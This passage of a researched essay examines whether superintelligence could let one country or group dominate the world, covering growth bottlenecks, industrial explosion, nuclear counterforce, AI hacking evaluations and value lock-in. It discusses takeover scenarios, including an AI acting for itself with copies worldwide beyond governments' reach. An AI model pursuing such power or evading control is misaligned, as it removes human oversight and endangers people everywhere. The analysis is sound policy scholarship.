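*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. Charles Jones also developed the model of research that underlies the calculations of r. The paper calls the tasks that hold back production "weak links". If every task is essential, total output stays finite even if the output of all but one task is infinite.

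They find that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even if existing machines had kept improving. Automating a task helps mainly because machines improve much faster than people do. AI could therefore set off a cycle in which automation produces new ideas and the ideas allow more automation.

Jones and Tonetti still expect the cycle to be slow. If AI continues the pattern of the past, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead starts to behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, incomes in their model become infinite, but not until around 2060, and only once machines have taken over the last of the weak links.

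Jones and Tonetti mark these figures as preliminary. They identified which tasks businesses had automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, a step they call "heroic". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that an earlier draft projected output only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might not be detectable until after 2100. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, notes that growth reaches only 13% a year by 2040 even in the fastest scenario, and argues that it will be at least 30% because automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

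That disagreement is mostly about when AI will be able to do nearly everything, which a forecast based on past automation can't settle. Once a general superintelligence existed, the remaining weak links would mainly be physical, so the 2.5% forecast is a poor guide to growth after that point.

Weak links also limit construction more than destruction. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) warns that weak links may bring the risks of AI sooner even as they delay its benefits, because breaking a single link can disable the whole chain. Improving a country's economy would require strengthening almost every link, but an attacker could do great damage by hacking only the financial system. Scarce resources are therefore a much better reason to doubt that a superintelligence would soon govern the world than to doubt that a catastrophe could happen soon.

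### Electricity, memory chips and permits

AI companies already face several physical shortages. A data centre that constantly draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, uses nearly 9 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. *Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2025) estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of all electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030. That is growth of about 15% a year, far slower than the growth of AI capabilities.

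New power stations also have to wait for grid connections. According to *Queued Up* (2024), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from requesting a connection to starting operation. Memory is scarce as well. SK Hynix, a leading maker of the fast memory used with AI chips, said in October 2025 that customers had already bought all its output for 2026.

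These delays have different causes. A government that treated AI as a war effort could approve grid connections in weeks and send memory chips to its favoured laboratory. It couldn't get a new chip factory that quickly, because builders need years to put one up and equip it with some of the most complicated machinery in the world. A superintelligence might shorten that time with better designs and schedules, but its first expansion would have to rely largely on factories and power stations that people had already built.

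### The industrial explosion

People who expect rapid growth answer that none of these inputs has to stay fixed. If AI-run robots could build factories, mines, power stations and more robots, physical inputs would grow along with the amount of thinking AI can do, and so would the limit they place on output. Forethought's researchers call this an industrial explosion.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder calculates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Binder is a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, he uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how quickly an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. If $100 billion worth of mines, power stations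 and factories could produce another $100 billion worth in a year, with machines doing all the work, the stock would double each year. Binder thinks his result holds even under heavy regulation, and he doesn't regard scarce raw materials as a hard barrier.

In the conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill divide the explosion into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots without human help, and finally machines build things with atomic precision. The two also discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week and the limits that natural resources would impose.

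| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.26 times | 10 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | About 1,000 times |
| 1 month | About 4,000 times | Resources would run out first |

The three-year row is close to the current growth rate. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output doubles about every three years on average, though the rate varies widely between types of robot. Most components are not in short supply, but the main exception, a gear mechanism for robot joints called the high-precision reducer, limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times what manufacturers make now. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise, but output can't grow much faster than it does today until new factories open.

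At 500,000 robots a year, manufacturers would need about 25 years to build one for each of the roughly 12.5 million people who work in American manufacturing. Binder's estimate is consistent with this, because it describes an economy that is already fully automated and is much less informative about how long it would take to get there. AI could speed up the first phase by directing human workers, as a skilled engineer can over the phone. That would be faster than waiting for robots, but it would leave the AI or its owner dependent on millions of people who could stop cooperating.

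An industrial explosion might not favour whoever led in AI. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage, so that one of them could reach AGI later than a rival and still become industrially dominant first. If so, the first to reach superintelligence would not necessarily be the first to have an overwhelming army.

The doubling time also determines how much a short lead matters. Suppose two countries start with equal industries, and one begins its industrial explosion four months before the other. If output doubles every year, the leader will have about 26% more industry when the second country starts. If output doubles every month, it will have 16 times as much. A 26% advantage would do little to frighten a well-armed rival, but a sixteenfold advantage might decide a war. At Binder's pace, then, a lead of a few months in AI would not by itself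 produce a decisive lead in material strength.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country that kept its advantage for longer might dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. The United States produces about 25% of world output, a third as much as the rest of the world combined. Suppose its economy grew by 30% a year and everyone else's by 3%. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would grow by about 26% a year (1.30 / 1.03 ≈ 1.26). For the United States to reach 90% of world output, that ratio would have to rise 27-fold, from one third to nine. The United States would pass half of world output in under five years and reach 90% in about 14.

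| Leader's annual growth | Everyone else's growth | Years to 50% of output | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 5 | 14 |
| 30% | 20% | 14 | 41 |
| 100% | 3% | 2 | 5 |
| 100% | 50% | 4 | 11 |

The result depends heavily on how quickly the rest of the world grows. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines why a gap in growth rates might arise and persist. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their shares of world output. But after AGI, a country could turn its output into more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, so its growth rate might rise as its economy expanded. A bigger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one, and a moderate lead would keep widening.

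Trade weakens this argument. If every country had the same AI, the 75% of the world economy outside the United States could trade as a single bloc and outgrow the American economy. A leader would need more than half of world output before it could be sure of outgrowing the rest. Forethought finds it plausible that the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70%. The leader would also have to replace essential imports. No country can make advanced chips by itself, and an American government that suddenly cut off trade would need to reproduce, among other things, the work of ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced chip-making machines.

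Forethought considers the spread of technology the most serious objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew so quickly in the 20th century. The leader's own companies would help them, since the most profitable use of AI would involve workers and factories all over the world. For example, an American AI might show a German company how to build robots in its existing factory, and Germany would then have both the robots and the knowledge of how to make them. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid many of its companies' most profitable sales.

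A comment on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that secrets would become much easier to keep once AI systems did the research. No human employee would know anything important enough to leak, and a spy couldn't get a job in a company staffed by AIs. This is a fair point about software, but physical products would be harder to keep secret because a rival can buy a robot and take it apart.

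For these reasons, Forethought thinks one country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A democracy with many competing companies might never make that effort, though an alliance or a small group that had seized power in a coup might. The United States and its allies already have more than half of world output and restrict exports of AI chips. But the members of a successful alliance would share control, and each might fear that the others would later outgrow it in the same way.

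A dominant economy could also lose its position once it reached the limits of technology and others caught up. Forethought suggests that the economy might prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Far more energy is available there, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth. If the economy took 90% of the solar system's resources, its temporary lead would become permanent.

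A single company would find this harder. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital, such as factories and machinery, at about $400 trillion. A company that had a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of its own capital would need nine doublings to exceed that total. If its capital doubled every month, this would take nine months, which might be before its monopoly ended. Forethought originally expected each doubling to take about a year, though it later came to think a faster pace more plausible after an intelligence explosion. With yearly doublings, the company would have to protect its monopoly for nine years, and its own government would see it becoming a greater industrial power than any state.

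## Whether armed rivals could be overcome and control kept

A country whose economy outgrew the rest of the world's would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. The fifth premise is that it could overcome these rivals and keep control over them.

Nuclear deterrence depends on a "second strike", the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon explains how this helps weak states in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflicts between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, decided by size and strength, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions,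 in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker side can therefore win if it cares more about the outcome.

Aschenbrenner expects the sensors, drones and interceptors he describes in *Situational Awareness* to end this protection. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib write in Lawfare that if this happened, the winner would be the only nuclear power left and could demand tribute from other countries or annex them. But they are unsure whether AI could disarm a nuclear state.

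In *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and in an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe three ways an attacker could try to overcome an armed rival: destroy its weapons before launch, shoot down its missiles, or disable the systems that transmit the order to fire.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies rely mainly on low-frequency sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that spot surface wakes. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) adds satellites with lasers, which in clear weather could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres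 of the surface. Underwater drones would then follow the submarine.

Defenders have simple ways to respond. They can jam sensors, play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or keep their submarines in protected waters close to home. Fearon reports a suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal.

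AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, the trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles. States already collect more satellite images than analysts can examine, and photographs from parades can be used to train AI to recognize the trucks. But crews can hide the trucks under nets or in tunnels and build dummies. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks AI may help deception more than detection.

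The attacker also has to destroy everything almost at once. Suppose a defender has 100 hidden launchers and submarines, and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% each, it rises to about 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of retaliation. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. In practice the failures wouldn't be independent, because one type of decoy that fooled the AI could save dozens of launchers. Nobody could rehearse the attack, so a president would have to trust an untested estimate.

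Pimpale gives a longer version of the argument in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* and avoids much of this difficulty by imagining a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and only a few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order retaliation. This is the most plausible version of a disarming strike, but it depends on the defender's complacency. A government that believed its rival had superintelligence could keep its launchers on the road and more of its submarines at sea.

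### Shooting down the missiles that remain

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike. If each surviving weapon in the example fired one warhead and the defences stopped 90% of warheads, the chance that none got through would rise from 37% to about 90%. But if a submarine fired 200 warheads, about 20 would still get through.

Present defences are far weaker. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired one at each of 44 warheads, it would stop about 24. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance of stopping it to about 96%, but there would be enough interceptors for only 11 warheads. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

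Pimpale argues that these limits are mostly a matter of cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. If AI lowered the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the rival had no such help, the advantage would reverse. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, mainly by automating design, testing and paperwork. For instance, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

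His own figures suggest that automating office work wouldn't be enough to make rockets ten times cheaper. Research and administration account for roughly 50–70% of spending at the two rocket companies he examines, so eliminating that spending would make rockets two or three times cheaper. To reach a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of the remaining cost, which includes welding, assembly, materials and engineering. That is possible if components also become much cheaper, but his argument then again faces the physical bottlenecks that limit industry in general.

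Rivals can also make interception harder with decoys, which often cost less than interceptors, and with hypersonic missiles, which can change course unpredictably. Even a perfect missile shield could leave a country's ports and cities exposed because, as Fearon notes, a state doesn't need missiles to deliver a bomb. Smugglers get large quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, so they might do the same with small nuclear devices. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

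### Disabling command systems

An attacker might instead stop the order to retaliate from reaching the missiles. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and communications links. Some command bunkers elsewhere lie 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten such networks, but also the hardest to assess.

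Defenders usually isolate their most important computers from outside networks and keep several independent ways of sending orders. An attacker also can't safely test its malware on the real system, because the defender might take an intrusion for the start of a war. Even destroying the system might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case the country is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed. A cyberattack would therefore mainly give the attacker time for a physical strike. Pimpale likewise thinks AI is unlikely to hack early-warning systems outright, but could delay or confuse them.

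The best public evidence about AI's hacking skill comes from AISI. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of its expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, in which a hacker breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where an attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

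In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed this attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The results show that an AI can connect many hacking skills into one long operation, though ten attempts are too few to show that Mythos is better than GPT-5.5 at the first task.

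They provide little evidence that it could disable a nuclear command system. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI's caveat that it had directed the model to attack "vulnerable networks" and given it access to them. A foreign intelligence service would first have to get access, possibly to computers with no outside connection, without alerting the people who guard them. A longer operation would also be less likely to succeed. If all steps were equally difficult and an agent couldn't retry a failed one, a 60% success rate over 32 steps would imply about 98.4% per step and only about 9% over 150 steps.

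These models are improving quickly, so the tests are a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do. But defenders can use similar models to find and repair weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports some sceptics' claim that GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If rival developers' models stay that close in ability, attackers will rarely have skills that no defender can obtain.

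### Whether defenders would adapt in time

All these countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI produces new military advantages faster than threatened states can respond. The United States tracked Soviet submarines surprisingly well from the 1960s to the 1980s because the Soviet navy was slow to adapt, but never well enough for a disarming strike.

Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to build the necessary weapons. He puts the present American lead at about seven months. Unless that lead grew, China would have equally good AI long before the United States finished building them, and China would see thousands of satellites going up. Software is easier to conceal. If an AI suddenly became much better at finding launchers in images that a government already had, the rival might not notice.

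People also disagree about how complete a first strike has to be. Many academics think that destroying 90% of an enemy's weapons achieves little, since the remaining 10% would be devastating. American policy has long attached more importance to limiting damage, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. AI could help a state limit the damage from retaliation well before it could help prevent retaliation entirely. Whether the state's leaders would then attack depends on how many of their own cities they were prepared to lose.

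Fearon does not assume that a superintelligence could do anything physics allows, because a discussion on those terms would have no limits. If it could control minds, he argues, nobody should race to build it, because people couldn't trust even their own government with it. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and that people trying to guess whether a superintelligence could disarm them may be like gorillas trying to guess how humans could defeat them. That is a fair reason to avoid certainty, but not knowing what a superintelligence could do isn't evidence that it could disarm its rivals.

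Nuclear deterrence may also work less well against an AI than against a state. Deterrence threatens something the opponent values, usually its cities or its government, and an AI acting for itself might not care about cities. It would still need electricity and chips while it depended on human industry, but if it had copies all over the world, a government would struggle to threaten it without threatening its own people or allies.

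### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this didn't give it control of the world. In those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and, in 1948, blockaded West Berlin. Three explanations are possible, and they have different implications for superintelligence.

The United States had very few atomic bombs during its nuclear monopoly. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), it had nine in July 1946, thirteen a year later and fifty in July 1948. None was ready to use, and assembling one took 39 men more than two days. If this is the whole reason the monopoly didn't let the United States overcome its rivals, we can learn little from it about superintelligence, because the leader in AI could copy software immediately and might also build weapons much faster.

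American leaders also lacked the will to attack. Winter-Levy says they didn't want another war or the blame for starting one, and thought the public wouldn't tolerate a preemptive nuclear strike. Not every owner of superintelligence would be so reluctant. A dictator might have fewer scruples, and so might a president who expected a bloodless victory. Pimpale argues that accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which might make a first strike seem more acceptable.

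Atomic bombs could destroy cities without giving the attacker control of the country. In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30–40% of Soviet industrial capacity, but it didn't think the attack would by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. Winter-Levy makes a similar point about Vietnam and the Taliban, which defeated the United States despite having far worse technology.

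The 1950s help separate these explanations. Pimpale believes the United States briefly had nuclear primacy then, meaning it could have disarmed the Soviet Union without suffering unacceptable retaliation. By Rosenberg's figures, the American arsenal grew from about 1,000 weapons in 1953 to 18,000 by the end of the decade. Yet the United States didn't attack, or intervene when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956. A shortage of bombs therefore can't be the only reason for its restraint. But by then Soviet weapons could reach America's allies in Europe, so the 1950s don't show what an entirely safe attacker would have done.

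A superintelligence with a large enough army of robots might be able to patrol streets and collect taxes, which nuclear weapons can't do. The nuclear monopoly is therefore strong evidence that having the best weapon doesn't automatically lead to world control, but weaker evidence that a superintelligence would fail to achieve it if its owner wanted control and had enough machines to occupy other countries.

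### How belief in the claim changes behaviour

A war could start because leaders fear that AI can defeat a second strike, even if it can't. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. Horowitz (2026) argues that AI's effect on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. A government that doubts its ability to retaliate might let junior officers launch missiles, or automate the decision as the Soviet Union partly did. Either would make retaliation more certain but also make accidents more likely.

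Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect sabotage by rivals to lead to a standoff they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the steps they foresee, from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on the computers and power supplies needed for training. If each side knows the other will do this, neither has much reason to begin an all-out race.

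To stop a rival's dangerous project, a state has to notice it in time, have the means to halt it, and make its owner back down instead of retaliating. Each step is doubtful. Training a superintelligence can look much like training a chatbot, and a developer could hide copies of its work in several places. Pimpale points out that sabotage has to come early, because by the time a rival's lead is obvious, sufficiently capable AI may already exist. But Rendall and colleagues expect political leaders to be most likely to dismiss the danger as science fiction early on, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. If an intelligence explosion were clearly under way, though, a government might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

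Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. A state would race because it expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. But if its rivals expect the same, they have a strong reason to attack first. Racing also leaves less time to ensure that people can control the system. And an advantage large enough to dominate other countries would let whoever held it dominate their own, so a race meant to protect democracy could undermine it.

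These dangers could change whether a state decides to race. Suppose, for example, that a state values winning the race against a rival at 100, mutual restraint at 60, and defeat or disaster at 0. If both states race, each is equally likely to win unless the race ends in disaster.

| State's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 0 |
| Race, with a 20% risk of disaster alone and 50% if both race | 80 | 25 |
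| Race, with a 50% risk of disaster alone and 70% if both race | 50 | 15 |

At the lower risk, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. At the higher risk, each state prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think cooperation could solve it. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states will race even when the risk is very high, because they consider defeat worse. That conclusion follows from the right-hand column only for a state that expects its rival to race.

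Trust would probably require inspections. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume as Fearon and Mueller, point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to see commercial and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree on features that would identify military systems. That might reduce some fears, but it wouldn't stop a civilian laboratory from starting an intelligence explosion.

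Rendall and colleagues also conclude that the United States should avoid provoking a race and work on safety both alone and with others. Their advice doesn't depend on superintelligence bringing world control, because a government that wrongly believes a rival is about to gain such control could start a war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

### Could control last?

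A winner that overcame every rival would still have to stay in power. Past rulers grew old and died, their officials quarrelled, and their successors changed course. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove these causes of change and let an institution pursue the same values for millions of years or longer.

The first step is to store a detailed record of the values, perhaps as an AI system that understands them. Engineers would keep many copies in different places and regularly compare them. If each copy of a digit had an independent 1% chance of corruption between checks, a majority of nine copies would be wrong only about once in 80 million checks. AI officials could consult or restore an original version of themselves whenever they suspected their goals had drifted. Machines would also do the policing.

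This argument assumes that engineers can give AI systems stable goals and that nobody outside the institution can overthrow it. It doesn't assume that a single state won an AI race, since most of the world's major powers could set up such an institution by agreement. The institution could protect a constitution as firmly as it could protect a tyranny.

To have a good chance of lasting millions of years, a regime would need an extremely low risk of falling each year. With an annual risk of 1%, it has even odds of surviving for 69 years. With a risk of 0.01%, it has even odds of surviving for about 6,900 years. For even odds of lasting a million years, its average annual risk can be no more than about one in 1.4 million.

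Copying protects against random errors much better than against shared ones. If every AI official had the same security flaw, an attacker who found it could take over all of them, and comparing copies wouldn't reveal a mistake they had all contained from the start. The stored values might also fail to settle a question nobody had foreseen, such as whether a digital copy of the ruler had the same authority as the original. Two groups of officials, both fully loyal to the founding text, could then go to war over what it meant.
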